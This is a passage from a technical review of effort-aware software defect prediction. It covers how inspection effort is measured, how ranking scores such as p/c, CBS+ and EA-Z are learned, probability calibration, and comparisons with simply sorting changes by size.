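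The change in the best algorithm is more troubling for earlier research. The best of the ten algorithms by PofB20 was also the best by NPofB20 12% of the time, when a random pick would have matched about 10% of the time. The two measures' rankings of the algorithms were also almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.11. A study that selected a model by PofB20 is therefore of very little use to a team choosing a model for ranking by *p*/*c*. Çarka and colleagues call for researchers to repeat such studies with the normalised measure. It is less clear how much a team would lose by using the wrong algorithm, since several may perform almost equally well.

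The choice of algorithm also depends on the budget. Çarka and colleagues compared algorithms by their NPofB at nine budgets from 10% to 90%, and by the average. The same algorithm came first on all ten scores in only 5 of 41 data sets. The full rankings of algorithms were more stable, with very strong correlations for 30 of the 45 pairs of scores. The researchers recommend reporting results at several budgets, which would also let a team look up the budget closest to its own.

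### Changes that arrive over time

A replay that ranks a whole pool suits a team preparing a release, since all the files are available to inspect. It is less suited to code changes, and Çarka and colleagues doubt that effort-aware measures make much sense for just-in-time prediction, because there is no list to rank when each warning is issued.

The queue shows how pooling can inflate a score. Suppose A, B and C arrive on Monday, D, E and F arrive on Tuesday, and the team can read 20% of each day's lines. On Monday it can read 170 lines, and it reads C, which is defective. On Tuesday it can read only 30 lines, too few for E, the change with the highest *p*/*c*, which has 40. The team finds one defect in two days. Ranking all six changes together, with the same total budget of 200 lines, finds two, because Monday's unused lines can be used on Tuesday's changes and the ranking can include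 changes that were never waiting at the same time.

Testing models on later periods than the ones they learned from solves part of the problem, because it prevents them from learning from future changes. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) divides each project's history into six-month periods, citing an earlier argument that random sampling does not reflect how software develops over time. But researchers still pool changes if they rank a whole test period together. Even Huang and colleagues' shorter test periods put two months of changes into one list.

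Bludau and Pretschner object that effort-aware evaluations neglect time. They propose measuring how much effort a team can save while still reviewing the defective changes, rather than how many defects it finds with a fixed amount of effort. In their evaluation, reviewers could skip an average of 46% of clean changes and still see 95% of defective ones, which saved 20% of the avoidable effort. If avoidable effort means the effort of reviewing clean changes, the skipped clean changes must have been smaller than average.

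A cutoff on *p* produces the same pattern in the six-change queue. If the team reviews every change with a *p* of at least 0.30, it reads A, B, C and E and finds all three defects. It skips D and F, two of the three clean changes, but they contain only 110 of the 410 lines in clean changes. The team can apply this cutoff to each change as it arrives, but it still reads 890 of the 1,000 lines, so the method is of little help to a team that has time for only 200.

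## What counts as effort

The scores and measures so far measure effort in lines of code, but reviewers spend time. The 100 respondents to a survey in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) reported a median of about three hours of code review a week, and the middle half reported between two and six. To convert three hours into a number of lines, a team has to assume that every line takes about the same time to review.

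### Why researchers count lines

Lines are easy to count before anyone starts reading, because version control systems hold the size of every file and change. Records of time are much coarser. *Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases* describes a system with detailed change records but time sheets that gave only each developer's monthly total. Developers worked on several changes in most months, and 14% of changes started in one month and ended in another, so the totals could not show how long any single change took.

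Like Mende and Koschke, Lavazza and colleagues accept that the effort of inspecting code depends largely on its size, but they link the effort of testing to its structure. They add that researchers often cite Mende and Koschke's best-known paper to justify counting lines, although it used cyclomatic complexity as its effort proxy. The mistake is understandable, since Mende and Koschke's German summary sets its budgets in lines.

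Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced, is one more than the number of decision points in a routine, such as conditions and loops. A fifty-line routine that always runs from top to bottom has a complexity of 1, while a six-line routine with three conditions has a complexity of 4.

Defenders of line counts point out that the two measures tend to rise together. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Lines of code are useful* cites correlations of 0.78 across more than 70,000 small C programs and 0.72 across more than 200,000 C files from Arch Linux. It argues that more elaborate measures predict other properties of code no better than a line count.

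More complete cost models still use lines as their unit. Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski (2020), in *Static source code metrics and static analysis warnings*, used one to determine when defect prediction saves money, given the cost of a bug relative to the cost of inspection. For example, if the flagged files have 10,000 lines and inspecting them catches 20 bugs, inspection saves money only when a bug costs more than reading 500 lines. If the remaining files have 90,000 lines and 30 bugs, leaving them uninspected makes sense only when a bug costs less than reading 3,000 lines. Both limits depend on lines being a good measure of effort.

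### When two proxies disagree

Lavazza and colleagues show that replacing one proxy with another almost always changes the result. Take a fixed ranking in which item *i* has size *s*ᵢ and complexity *q*ᵢ. One effort model charges *a* hours per line and the other charges *b* hours per unit of complexity, with *a* and *b* chosen so that both give the same total for the whole system. If the models agree at every budget on how many items the team can finish, they must also agree on the cumulative effort after each item:

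*a*(*s*₁ + … + *s*ⱼ) = *b*(*q*₁ + … + *q*ⱼ) for every *j*.

Subtracting the equation for *j* − 1 from the equation for *j* gives *as*ⱼ = *bq*ⱼ, so every item must have the same ratio of size to complexity. If the ratio varies, the models give different results at some budget, and at least one of them is wrong there.

A high correlation does not remove the problem, because the proof requires exact proportionality. Suppose a system has two files of 100 lines each, with complexities of 4 and 16, and the simpler file is ranked first. Inspecting that file takes 50% of the total effort if effort is measured in lines, but 20% if it is measured in complexity. A reviewer with a 20% budget can therefore finish the file if effort is measured in complexity, but can't finish either file if it is measured in lines.

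The proof does not establish how large the disagreement will be, so Lavazza and colleagues measured it on public NASA data. They trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for estimating probabilities, on each project's lines and complexity per line. They scored the same rankings twice, once with lines as effort and once with complexity. The table gives the share of defective modules found within 20% of the effort for five projects, and the average for all 11 that they tabulate.

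| Project | Ranked by *p*: lines as effort | Ranked by *p*: complexity as effort | Ranked by *p*/lines: lines as effort | Ranked by *p*/lines: complexity as effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| PC3 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| PC4 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| PC5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| MC2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Average of 11 projects | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

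The first two columns of scores are PofB20, on which a random order would score about 0.20. In PC3, the model does clearly worse than that if effort is measured by lines and almost twice as well if it is measured by complexity. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the top-ranked modules contain a smaller share of the project's complexity than of its lines, so more of them fit within the budget when effort is measured by complexity.

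All the projects but PC1 (10 of 11) fall below 0.20 when effort is measured in lines, and seven do when it is measured by complexity. Popt, which covers all budgets, is higher with complexity in every project, and it changes most in PC5, from 0.32 to 0.50. Even a perfect detector's curve depends on the effort measure, and looks better with lines in PC5 and with complexity in PC4.

Dividing *p* by lines makes the results much less sensitive to the proxy on average. All 11 projects then score above 0.20 under both effort models. Changing the proxy from lines to complexity raises the score in five projects, lowers it in five and leaves one unchanged. These data therefore still support ranking by *p*/*c* over *p* when the proxy changes, although the score for a single project can change a lot.

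Lavazza and colleagues also tried measuring effort as 0.2 × lines + 0.8 × complexity, which gave a curve between those for lines alone and complexity alone. Lines can contribute more than complexity to this total despite their smaller weight, because modules usually have many more lines than decision points. A module with 100 lines and a complexity of 10 gets 20 units of effort from its lines and 8 from its complexity.

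The study did not check either proxy against measured time. Lavazza and colleagues call the NASA results purely demonstrative. The results do not show that 0.39 is a more accurate score for PC3 than 0.12, and both scores could be wrong.

### Which code measures track recorded effort

In *Is lines of code a good measure of effort in effort-aware models?*, Shihab, Kamei and colleagues (2013) had explicit records of effort for four open-source projects, which most studies lack. They compared lines of code with measures of complexity, size and churn (the amount of code developers have added or changed over time). A combination of all three kinds of measure tracked the recorded effort better than lines of code alone.

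The choice of effort measure had little effect on which files the models flagged, but much more on the estimated amount of work. Estimates based on line counts were about 66% below those of the best predictor. A job estimated at 10 hours from the line count would take about 29 hours by the better estimate.

These two results are consistent, because a proxy that understates the effort of every file by the same proportion changes neither the ranking nor a budget set as a percentage. The error still matters when a manager converts the list into working hours. But both results are about the effort of fixing bugs, and a hard bug may take days to fix in a file that takes ten minutes to read. Lavazza and colleagues cite the study as evidence about the effort of analysing modules, which goes beyond what it measured.

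### Measured review time

Many studies still use the dates on a code change to estimate review effort. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) uses the number of review comments on a pull request (a proposed code change) and the time until it is merged. The paper acknowledges that the time to merge also reflects queues, automated tests, release schedules and reviewers' availability. The numbers of changed lines and files were more closely related to review workload than to whether the project accepted the change, which is some support for using size and spread as proxies for effort.

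Elapsed time can change without a matching change in reading, as an experiment at Meta shows. Authors there sometimes ask a whole team to review a code change, and then nobody in particular takes responsibility. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, ran a randomised trial with 12,500 authors in which the system picked one person to review such changes. Time in review fell by 11.6%, and the researchers found no sign that reviewers were rushing.

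Meta can tell the difference because it logs how long reviewers look at each change. Rigby and colleagues also used these logs to measure familiarity, as the time a candidate reviewer had spent on an author's changes over the previous 90 days. This was the most important input to their model for recommending reviewers, but the model predicts who will do a review and does not measure how much time familiarity saves.

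Review time can vary greatly between people. In *Defying the Odds* (2024), 35 participants reviewed a three-file smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The median time was about 52 minutes, but individual times ranged from 7 minutes to more than 6 hours. Self-reported times are a poor substitute for measured ones. Ten participants reported needing far more time than the researchers had measured, and 16 reported needing less.

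Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, came closer to measuring the effort of reading particular lines. They tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners who reviewed four Python files and measured how long their gaze rested on selected passages. A six-line passage took about 15 seconds, and a 25-line passage took about 25 seconds. The longer passage had more than four times as many lines but took less than twice as long.

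Khojah and colleagues attribute such differences to complexity. The six lines contained nested conditions, whereas a five-line temperature conversion in another file followed the same pattern as the functions around it. The comparison is direct evidence that effort per line varies, though it covers only seven passages and the times include only steady gazes at them.

Reviewers' beliefs about who wrote the code can also affect how long they spend on it. When Khojah and colleagues labelled the 25 lines as written by a language model, reviewers spent about 15 seconds longer on them, although humans had written all the code. A line count would not capture this difference.

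### Confirming or refuting a suspicion

A warning that points to a possible defect may not shorten an inspection. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recorded more than 50 hours of work by 29 developers, who carried out 72 reviews. Some reviewers started without a review, some with one written by ChatGPT, and some with one that correctly identified every problem the researchers had planted. Even the reviewers with the fully correct review saved no time, because they had to interpret each comment and check it against the code.

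Extra material can make reviews take longer. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta of a tool that suggests code in response to reviewers' comments. When reviewers could see the suggestions, they spent 6.7% more time looking at changes, according to the results table (the text gives 5.5%). The suggestions were meant for the people who wrote the changes, but the reviewers were checking them too. In a second trial, the tool collapsed the suggestions for reviewers, and the increase was no longer statistically significant.

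The effort of checking a suspicion may also depend on whether it is correct. A reviewer can sometimes confirm a defect with one failing example, but to rule it out may have to trace every way the code can run. If confirming takes *a* minutes and refuting takes *b*, the expected effort is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*,

and this takes the place of *c* in the ranking score. Suppose two warnings each have a 50% chance of being correct and take 5 minutes to confirm. The first also takes 5 minutes to refute, but the second takes 35. Their expected efforts are 5 and 20 minutes, so the first should rank higher even though both are equally likely to be correct.

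A team also has to decide whether its budget covers the work that follows finding a defect. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes the time that authors and reviewers spend "shepherding" a change from first draft to merge as the largest burden of review at Google. If each defect adds the same follow-up time *r*, the score becomes *p*/(*c* + *pr*). This equals 1/(*c*/*p* + *r*), so the order is the same as for *p*/*c*, but the team doesn't get as far down the list.

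### A fixed cost for each item

Before reading the first changed line, a reviewer has to open the item, find out what it is for and recall the surrounding code. A line count makes a one-line change almost free. Adding a fixed cost *f* to each item gives the score

*p*/(*c* + *f*).

If opening a change takes as much effort as reading 10 lines, the total effort for the six-change queue rises from 1,000 to 1,060 line-equivalents, and a 20% budget rises from 200 to 212.

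| Change | Lines | Effort with fixed cost | *p* | Expected defects per 100 line-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 40 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 150 | 160 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| F | 10 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| A | 400 | 410 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B | 300 | 310 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| D | 100 | 110 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The team inspects E and C, which takes 210 line-equivalents of effort, and finds two defects. Under the old effort model, it also inspected F, so it took three inspections to find the same two defects. If opening a change really takes as much effort as reading 10 lines and the team still follows the old order, it uses 70 line-equivalents on E and F, has too little left for C and finds only one defect.

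F's place in the queue depends heavily on *f*, the fixed effort of opening a change. F drops below C once that effort equals about 3 lines, and below A at 16. As *f* grows, differences in length matter less, and the order approaches a ranking by *p* alone. Size sorting suffers most from this fixed effort because it opens so many tiny changes.

Real reviews show some sign of a fixed effort that doesn't depend on the size of the change. *DeputyDev* (2025), a company's evaluation of its own AI review assistant, reports that small pull requests have a disproportionate influence on the average review time per line. A fixed effort per review would produce this pattern, but review times in hours can include waiting as well as reading.

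A team that logs active review time can estimate the fixed effort per review by fitting a straight line to minutes against lines of code. If a typical review takes 2 minutes plus 0.2 minutes per line, the fixed effort is equivalent to reviewing 2/0.2 = 10 lines. Complexity and familiarity also affect the time, so the fit is better if the team includes them or compares similar changes.

### Items without lines

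Minutes are the natural unit of effort for tool warnings and bug reports, because a warning may point to a single line but require the reviewer to understand several files, and a bug report has no lines of code. A team can log how long people take to settle each type of warning or report and use the average for that type as *c* for the next one. The average is better than the median because a few very long investigations use up a significant part of the budget.

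Some evaluations instead count how many findings a person reads for each confirmed problem, which is 1 divided by precision. This count measures effort fairly only when findings take about equally long to check. Suppose one in four of tool A's warnings is correct and each takes 15 minutes to check, while one in ten of tool B's is correct and each takes 2 minutes. A person using tool A checks fewer warnings per confirmed problem, 4 rather than 10, but spends 60 minutes on them, compared with 20 minutes using tool B.

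Logged minutes can also mislead, because a short review may be careless. Rigby and colleagues mention that SmartBear's code review tool has tracked viewing time since 2006 to identify reviewers who approve a change too quickly for its size. If a team includes such approvals in its averages, it will underestimate the effort a proper inspection takes and rank those items too high.

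## How ranking scores are learned

Ranking by *p*/*c* needs an effort *c*, which a team can count or measure, and a probability *p*, which a model has to learn from past items with known labels. Researchers account for effort at different stages. Some train the model to predict a quantity that includes effort, and some divide the model's predictions by effort. Others search for the model whose ranking finds the most defects in past data.

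### Regression on defect density

Kamei and colleagues built effort into the training target. Their method, effort-aware linear regression (EALR), gives each past change *x* the density

*D*(*x*) = *Y*(*x*) / Effort(*x*),

where *Y*(*x*) is 1 for a defective change and 0 for a clean one, and effort is the number of lines added or deleted. The regression finds the weighted sum of the change's characteristics that comes closest to *D* on the training data. For a new change, the predicted density is the ranking score.

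The characteristics come from a set of 14 metrics that Kamei and colleagues calculated from version control records:

- Diffusion: the numbers of subsystems, directories and files that the change touches, and its entropy, which measures how evenly its lines fall across the files.
- Size: lines added, lines deleted, and the length of the file before the change.
- Purpose: whether the change repairs a defect.
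- History: how many developers have changed the same files, how long ago on average the files last changed, and how many different changes those last ones were.
- Experience: how many changes the author has made in total, recently, and in the same subsystem.

The entropy of a change to *n* files is −Σ *q*ₖ log₂ *q*ₖ divided by its maximum, log₂ *n*, where *q*ₖ is the share of the changed lines in file *k*. A change with 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files has an entropy of 1.46 before the division and 0.92 after it.

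A metric can be positively associated with one target and negatively associated with another. In the commercial projects, changes that spread across more of the system were more likely to be defective but had a lower defect density, probably because such changes are also long.

EALR uses 12 of the 14 metrics. It leaves out lines added and lines deleted because together they make up the effort in the target. The density of a defective change is 1 divided by its size, so a model with size among its inputs could fit part of the target by arithmetic, without learning which changes are risky. However, leaving out size also removes useful information, since larger changes are more likely to be defective and the team knows the size of a change as soon as it arrives.

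Density is also an awkward target for linear regression. Every clean change has a density of 0. In the six-change queue, the defective changes E, C and A have densities of 0.025, 0.0067 and 0.0025, while a defective one-line change would have a density of 1. Regression minimises the sum of squared errors, and predicting 0 for that one-line change would add 160,000 times as much to the sum as predicting 0 for A. The fit therefore depends mostly on tiny defective changes, and a large defective change has almost the same density as a clean one. Huang and colleagues add that the relationship between the metrics and density may not be linear. In the original study, inspecting changes in EALR's order found 35% of defective changes within 20% of the effort.

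### Classifying first, then dividing by size

A classifier has an easier task, because it only has to separate defective items from clean ones. The team can divide by size afterwards.

The crudest version, label/lines, uses only the predicted label. A flagged item scores 1/*c* and every other item scores 0, so flagged items with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 are treated alike and all unflagged items tie for last. Probability/lines uses the full probability and is the *p*/*c* rule. Guo and colleagues (2024) trace label/lines to Mende and Koschke and probability/lines to later work by Yang and colleagues. They put several newer methods in the same group because these also divide *p* by lines, although they obtain *p* from deep learning, ensembles of models or partly labelled data.

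Mende and Koschke also tried a gentler adjustment for effort. Guo, Shepperd and Li (2018), in *Bridging Effort-Aware Prediction and Strong Classification*, give its formula as *p* × (1 − *c*/*c*ₘₐₓ), where *c*ₘₐₓ is the effort of the largest item in the pool. The largest item always scores 0, however likely it is to be defective. A single huge item also makes the adjustment almost disappear for most other items, so they are ranked almost entirely by *p*. In the six open-source projects of the 2018 study, three-quarters of the changes had fewer than 52 lines, but a few had more than 6,000. If *c*ₘₐₓ is 6,000, a 52-line change keeps 99% of its *p*.

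### Classifying before sorting

Huang and colleagues' CBS+ (from "classify before sorting") uses the classifier's label and its probability. It works as follows:

1. Remove clean changes from the training data at random until half of the remaining changes are defective.
2. Drop lines added and lines deleted, which the sorting step will use, along with two metrics that largely duplicate others.
3. Put several of the remaining metrics on a logarithmic scale and fit a logistic regression.
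4. Put new changes with a *p* of at least 0.5 in one list and the rest in another.
5. Sort each list by *p*/size, highest first, and append the probably clean list to the probably defective one.

An earlier version, CBS, discarded the changes that were probably clean and sorted the rest by size alone. When the classifier flags few changes, this leaves part of the inspection budget unused. Sorting by size also puts tiny changes first even when they are unlikely to be defective. In tests on later periods of the same projects, CBS and CBS+ had almost the same average recall (46% and 47%), but CBS averaged 12 initial false alarms and CBS+ averaged 1. In tests on projects that the model had not trained on, CBS averaged 683 and CBS+ averaged 1.

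This improvement requires finely graded probabilities. When Huang and colleagues replaced the logistic regression, the initial false alarms on unfamiliar projects rose to 659 with a support vector machine and 572 with a nearest-neighbour classifier. They used the default settings of Weka, a machine-learning toolkit, which probably made both classifiers give most changes a *p* close to 0 or 1. Sorting by *p*/size is then almost the same as sorting each list by size, which is what CBS did.

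The cutoff also causes a delay in the middle of the list. In the six-change queue, only A and C reach 0.5, so CBS+ orders the changes C, A, E, F, B, D. C takes the first 150 lines and A the next 400, so the reviewer does not start E, which has the highest *p*/*c*, until line 551. The slow stretch in the Eclipse Platform curve had the same cause. Large changes are more likely to be defective, and other metrics, such as the number of files touched, partly reflect their size. Large changes therefore often end up in the probably defective list, ahead of every small change in the other list. Once reviewers got past these large changes, recall rose quickly again and soon reached almost 90%.

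Lowering the cutoff, which Huang and colleagues call λ, finds more defects but requires reviewers to open more changes. At λ = 0 there is only one list, and CBS+ simply ranks changes by probability/size. In the tests on later periods, that setting found 65% of defective changes instead of 47%, but reviewers had to open 81% of all changes instead of 33%. At λ = 0.9 the first list consists mainly of large changes, so reviewers use up their budget and find few defects.

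The table applies several of these scores to the queue, with a budget of 200 lines.

| Score | Order | Inspected | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability/lines | E, F, C, A, B, D | E, F, C | 2 of 3 |
| Label/lines, cutoff 0.5 | C, A, then the rest in any order | C | 1 of 3 |
| *p* × (1 − *c*/*c*ₘₐₓ) | C, E, B, D, F, A | C, E | 2 of 3 |
| CBS+, λ = 0.5 | C, A, E, F, B, D | C | 1 of 3 |
| CBS+, λ = 0.25 | E, C, A, B, F, D | E, C | 2 of 3 |

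A cutoff of λ = 0.25 removes F, a tiny change that is probably clean, and the team finds two defects by opening only two changes. A team can choose λ without labels, since the number of changes that fit in the budget depends only on their scores and sizes. It can rank the waiting changes at several cutoffs and use the lowest cutoff that keeps the number of changes to open manageable.

### Optimising the order directly

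The methods so far fit a model to labels or densities and then use it to produce a ranking. A closer fit does not guarantee a better order. Suppose two modules contain 3 and 4 defects. Predictions of 4 and 3 are each off by one but reverse the order, while predictions of 10 and 20 are far off but preserve it. *A learning to rank approach to software defect prediction* argues for optimising the ranking directly for this reason, and because noisy data makes exact defect counts very hard to predict.

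Rao and colleagues applied the idea to inspection effort in EALTR (effort-aware learning to rank), a regression model trained by searching for the weights that maximise the share of defects found within 20% of the code. That share changes in jumps, because a slight adjustment to the weights usually leaves the order of the items, and so the number of defects found, unchanged. Standard fitting methods are therefore unsuitable, because they rely on small adjustments to show which direction reduces the error.

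Researchers therefore use evolutionary algorithms. These start with many random sets of weights and replay the inspection of the training data with each one. They keep the sets that find the most defects, combine them and alter them at random to produce the next generation, and repeat this many times.

This kind of search can overfit to one training pool and one budget, especially if a few large items determine how much fits within the budget. EALTR also has to learn from data to divide by effort, whereas probability/lines already does so. Guo and colleagues suspect that having to learn this puts regression methods at a disadvantage, and they note that EALTR beat size sorting on only 14 of 30 data sets. Yu and colleagues later added a re-ranking step to reduce EALTR's initial false alarms. The extended version outperformed some of the classifier-based methods that keep initial false alarms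 below ten.

Chen and colleagues' method, MULTI, produces a set of models that suit different inspection budgets. It uses an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II to search for models that find many defects with little effort, and discards a model only if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. In the six-change queue, inspecting E requires reading 40 lines and finds one defect, inspecting E and C requires 190 lines and finds two, and inspecting E, C and A requires 590 lines and finds all three. All three selections pass this test, because each one that finds more defects also requires more reading. The selection of E, F and C fails it, because E and C alone contain the same two defects in ten fewer lines.

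The search produces a set of models, and the team must still choose one. A model with a good balance on the training data may also have a worse balance on new changes. In a related method, MOOAC, Yu and colleagues used NSGA-II only to train a classifier and then ranked items as CBS+ does.

No learning method is best in every setting. According to Guo and colleagues, Yu and colleagues compared 34 algorithms. Among those with few initial false alarms, a linear learning-to-rank model did best when tested on a new release of the same project, and a ranking version of the support vector machine did best when tested on a different project.

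### Small errors in probability, large errors in rank

Dividing by size can turn a trivial error in *p* into a serious error in the ranking. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a small defective item has a *p* of 0.02 and a score of 0.0025, which implies a length of eight lines. If the classifier had given it a *p* of 0.01, its score would be half as high, it would rank behind a much larger item, and recall within the budget would fall from 100% to 67%.

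An error of *δ* in the probability changes the score by *δ*/*c*, which is largest for short items. Relative to the score, the change is *δ*/*p*, which is largest when *p* is close to zero. Large relative errors are therefore common, because most items in a typical project are clean and a good classifier gives most of them a *p* close to zero. Some classifiers give a *p* of exactly 0. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier that estimates *p* as the fraction of eight similar past items that were defective can only produce multiples of 1/8. If none of the eight was defective, the new item scores 0 and goes to the bottom of the list, even if it is one line long.

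Guo and colleagues' remedy, EA-Z, sets a floor *ζ* (zeta) under the probability:

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *ζ*) + *ζ*, with ranking score *p*′/*c*.

They use *ζ* = 0.05, which compresses the range from 0–1 to 0.05–1. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 become 0.0595 and 0.069, so the higher one now raises the score by only 16% instead of doubling it.

The new score can also be written as

*p*′/*c* = (1 − *ζ*) × *p*/*c* + *ζ* × 1/*c*.

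Sorting by 1/*c* puts the smallest items first, so EA-Z is a weighted mixture of probability/lines and size sorting. The highest possible *p*′ is 1/*ζ* times the lowest, or 20 times when *ζ* = 0.05. If one item is then more than 20 times as long as another, no difference in probability can put the longer one first. As *ζ* grows, smaller differences in size decide the order. At *ζ* = 1 only size matters, though the queue reaches the size order well before that.

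| *ζ* | Order | Defects found in 200 lines | Initial false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | E, F, C, A, B, D | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| 0.05 | F, E, C, A, D, B | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | F, E, D, C, B, A | 1 of 3 | 1 |

Guo and colleagues tested EA-Z in the same 61 experiments they used to compare *p* with *p*/*c*. The experiments used 72 data sets, and the training data came from an earlier release of the same project or from a different project. Running each experiment with 16 learning algorithms gave 976 results for each score. The table gives the averages.

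| Score | Recall@20% | Normalised Popt | IFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.153 | 0.389 | 1.85 |
| Label/lines | 0.370 | 0.549 | 6.34 |
| CBS+ | 0.389 | 0.602 | 6.50 |
| Probability/lines | 0.587 | 0.791 | 13.25 |
| EA-Z | 0.605 | 0.813 | 14.20 |

The floor adds less than two percentage points to the recall of probability/lines, a small gain compared with that from dividing by lines. EA-Z had higher recall than probability/lines in 512 of the 976 comparisons, equal recall in 293 and lower recall in 171. Part of the gain may come from moving towards size sorting, which had an average recall of 63% on the same data. Guo and colleagues chose a floor of 0.05 by intuition, then tried values from 0.005 to 0.1 and found little improvement above 0.05. But they ran this check on the same data, so it is not independent evidence for the value.

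A better classifier also does not necessarily give a better ranking. In the 2018 study, Guo and colleagues compared ROC area with normalised Popt for 11 learning algorithms on six projects and found no positive relationship. Some models with a ROC area of only about 0.6 reached a Popt of about 0.87. After the researchers removed the unusually large changes, which made up less than 15% of the data, the two measures had a moderate correlation of 0.575. This suggests that a few huge changes dominated the scores. Removing them is less helpful in practice, because a team still has to decide how to inspect them.

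### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about a fifth of the changes with a *p* of 0.2 turn out to be defective. Recalibration replaces each *p* with an adjusted value *g*(*p*), where *g* is usually strictly increasing. When it is, the ranking by *p* and the ROC area stay the same.

Applying *g* to the probabilities can change a ranking by *p*/*c*, because the ranking depends on the ratios between them. Item *i* comes before item *j* when *p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ is greater than *c*ᵢ/*c*ⱼ. To preserve the order whatever the sizes, *g* must keep these probability ratios the same, so it must multiply every *p* by the same number. EA-Z also adds a constant, so it changes the order.

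A model trained on balanced data, as CBS+ is, needs its probabilities recalibrated. Suppose 10% of real changes are defective but half of the training changes are. Balancing then multiplies the odds of a defect, *p*/(1 − *p*), by nine, so dividing the predicted odds by nine corrects the probabilities. The table applies this correction to the queue's probabilities, assuming they came from such a model.

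| Change | Lines | Original *p* | Original *p*/*c*, per 100 lines | Corrected *p* | Corrected *p*/*c*, per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.045 | 0.114 |
| C | 150 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.143 | 0.095 |
| A | 400 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.308 | 0.077 |
| F | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.006 | 0.058 |
| B | 300 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| D | 100 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The correction leaves the order by *p* unchanged, but it moves F from second place to fourth in the order by *p*/*c*. It divides small probabilities by almost nine but lowers A's probability only from 0.80 to 0.31, so large, risky changes move up relative to small, safe ones.

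The CBS+ cutoff also has to move from 0.5 to 0.1, because an original *p* of 0.5 corresponds to a corrected *p* of 0.1, the prevalence. If a team corrected the probabilities but kept the cutoff at 0.5, no change in the queue would reach it, and CBS+ would rank the whole queue by probability/size.

*On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (Shahini, Bartel and Pohl, 2025) measured the calibration of three published models. DeepJIT is a neural network that reads code changes and their descriptions, CodeBERT4JIT does the same with a pre-trained language model, and LApredict is a logistic regression based on the number of lines added. The data came from the open-source projects Qt and OpenStack, in which 8% and 13% of the changes, respectively, were defective.

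The researchers grouped predictions into 15 ranges of probability. In each range they compared the average predicted probability with the share of changes that were actually defective. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each range. They then tried two corrections, each fitted on separate data. Platt scaling multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one number and adds another, while temperature scaling only divides it by a number.

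| Model and project | Original error | After Platt scaling | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJIT, OpenStack | 35% | 2% | 36% |
| DeepJIT, Qt | 33% | 2% | 34% |
| CodeBERT4JIT, OpenStack | 12% | 4% | 6% |
| CodeBERT4JIT, Qt | 8% | 2% | 4% |
| LApredict, OpenStack | 9% | 8% | 9% |
| LApredict, Qt | 3% | 3% | 2% |

DeepJIT's probabilities were too high over most of the range. Platt scaling can shift them all down, as the correction for balanced data does. Temperature scaling can only move probabilities towards 0.5 or away from it, which is probably why it did not help. LApredict gained little from Platt scaling. This is unsurprising because both are logistic regressions and LApredict's error was already fairly low.

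Platt scaling pushed most of the probabilities from DeepJIT and CodeBERT4JIT below 0.5, so a fixed cutoff of 0.5 would flag almost nothing. Shahini and colleagues recommend choosing a new cutoff. They write that neither correction alters a model's accuracy, but for Platt scaling this is true only if the cutoff moves with the probabilities.

A model with a low calibration error can still rank changes poorly by *p*/*c*, because the error averages absolute gaps in probability and the ranking depends on relative gaps. If a model gives a *p* of 0.01 to many changes whose true probability is 0.03, the gap is only two percentage points, but their scores are a third of what they should be. Nearly all of CodeBERT4JIT's original predictions fell in the lowest range, where they were too low. Shahini and colleagues did not measure whether recalibration helped reviewers find more defects within a budget.

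Calibration also depends on correct labels, because a model can match wrong labels perfectly and still give the wrong probability of a real defect. Refactoring, in which developers reorganise code without changing what it does, can lead to wrong labels. If a developer moves a faulty line to another file, SZZ may wrongly identify the move as the change that introduced the defect. Niu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing*, corrected the labels of 355 changes in a public data set by separating refactoring from other edits. Two of the six models they tested performed better on the corrected data, and the other four, including DeepJIT and LApredict, showed no significant difference.

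## Whether trained models beat sorting by size

Training a model requires labelled history, which a new project does not have, whereas sorting by size requires only a line count. There is also reason to expect size sorting to work, because Koru and colleagues had found that small modules tend to have more defects per line than large ones. In 2016, researchers began to dispute whether trained models outperform size sorting by enough to justify the extra work.

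### Twelve ways to sort without labels

In *Effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) ranked changes from the six open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues had published, using one metric at a time, lowest value first. They tried 12 of the 14 metrics. They left out lines added and lines deleted, as Kamei and colleagues had done for EALR, the regression on defect density, so none of the 12 rankings was strictly a sort by change size. The best ranking was LT, which starts with changes to the shortest files. AGE, which starts with changes to the most recently modified files, also did well.

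In the time-ordered tests, the researchers trained EALR on two months of changes, skipped the next two months, and tested all the rankings on the two months after that. They then moved all three periods forward by a month and repeated the test. When inspection was limited to 20% of the changed lines, LT found 43% of defective changes on average and EALR found 31%.

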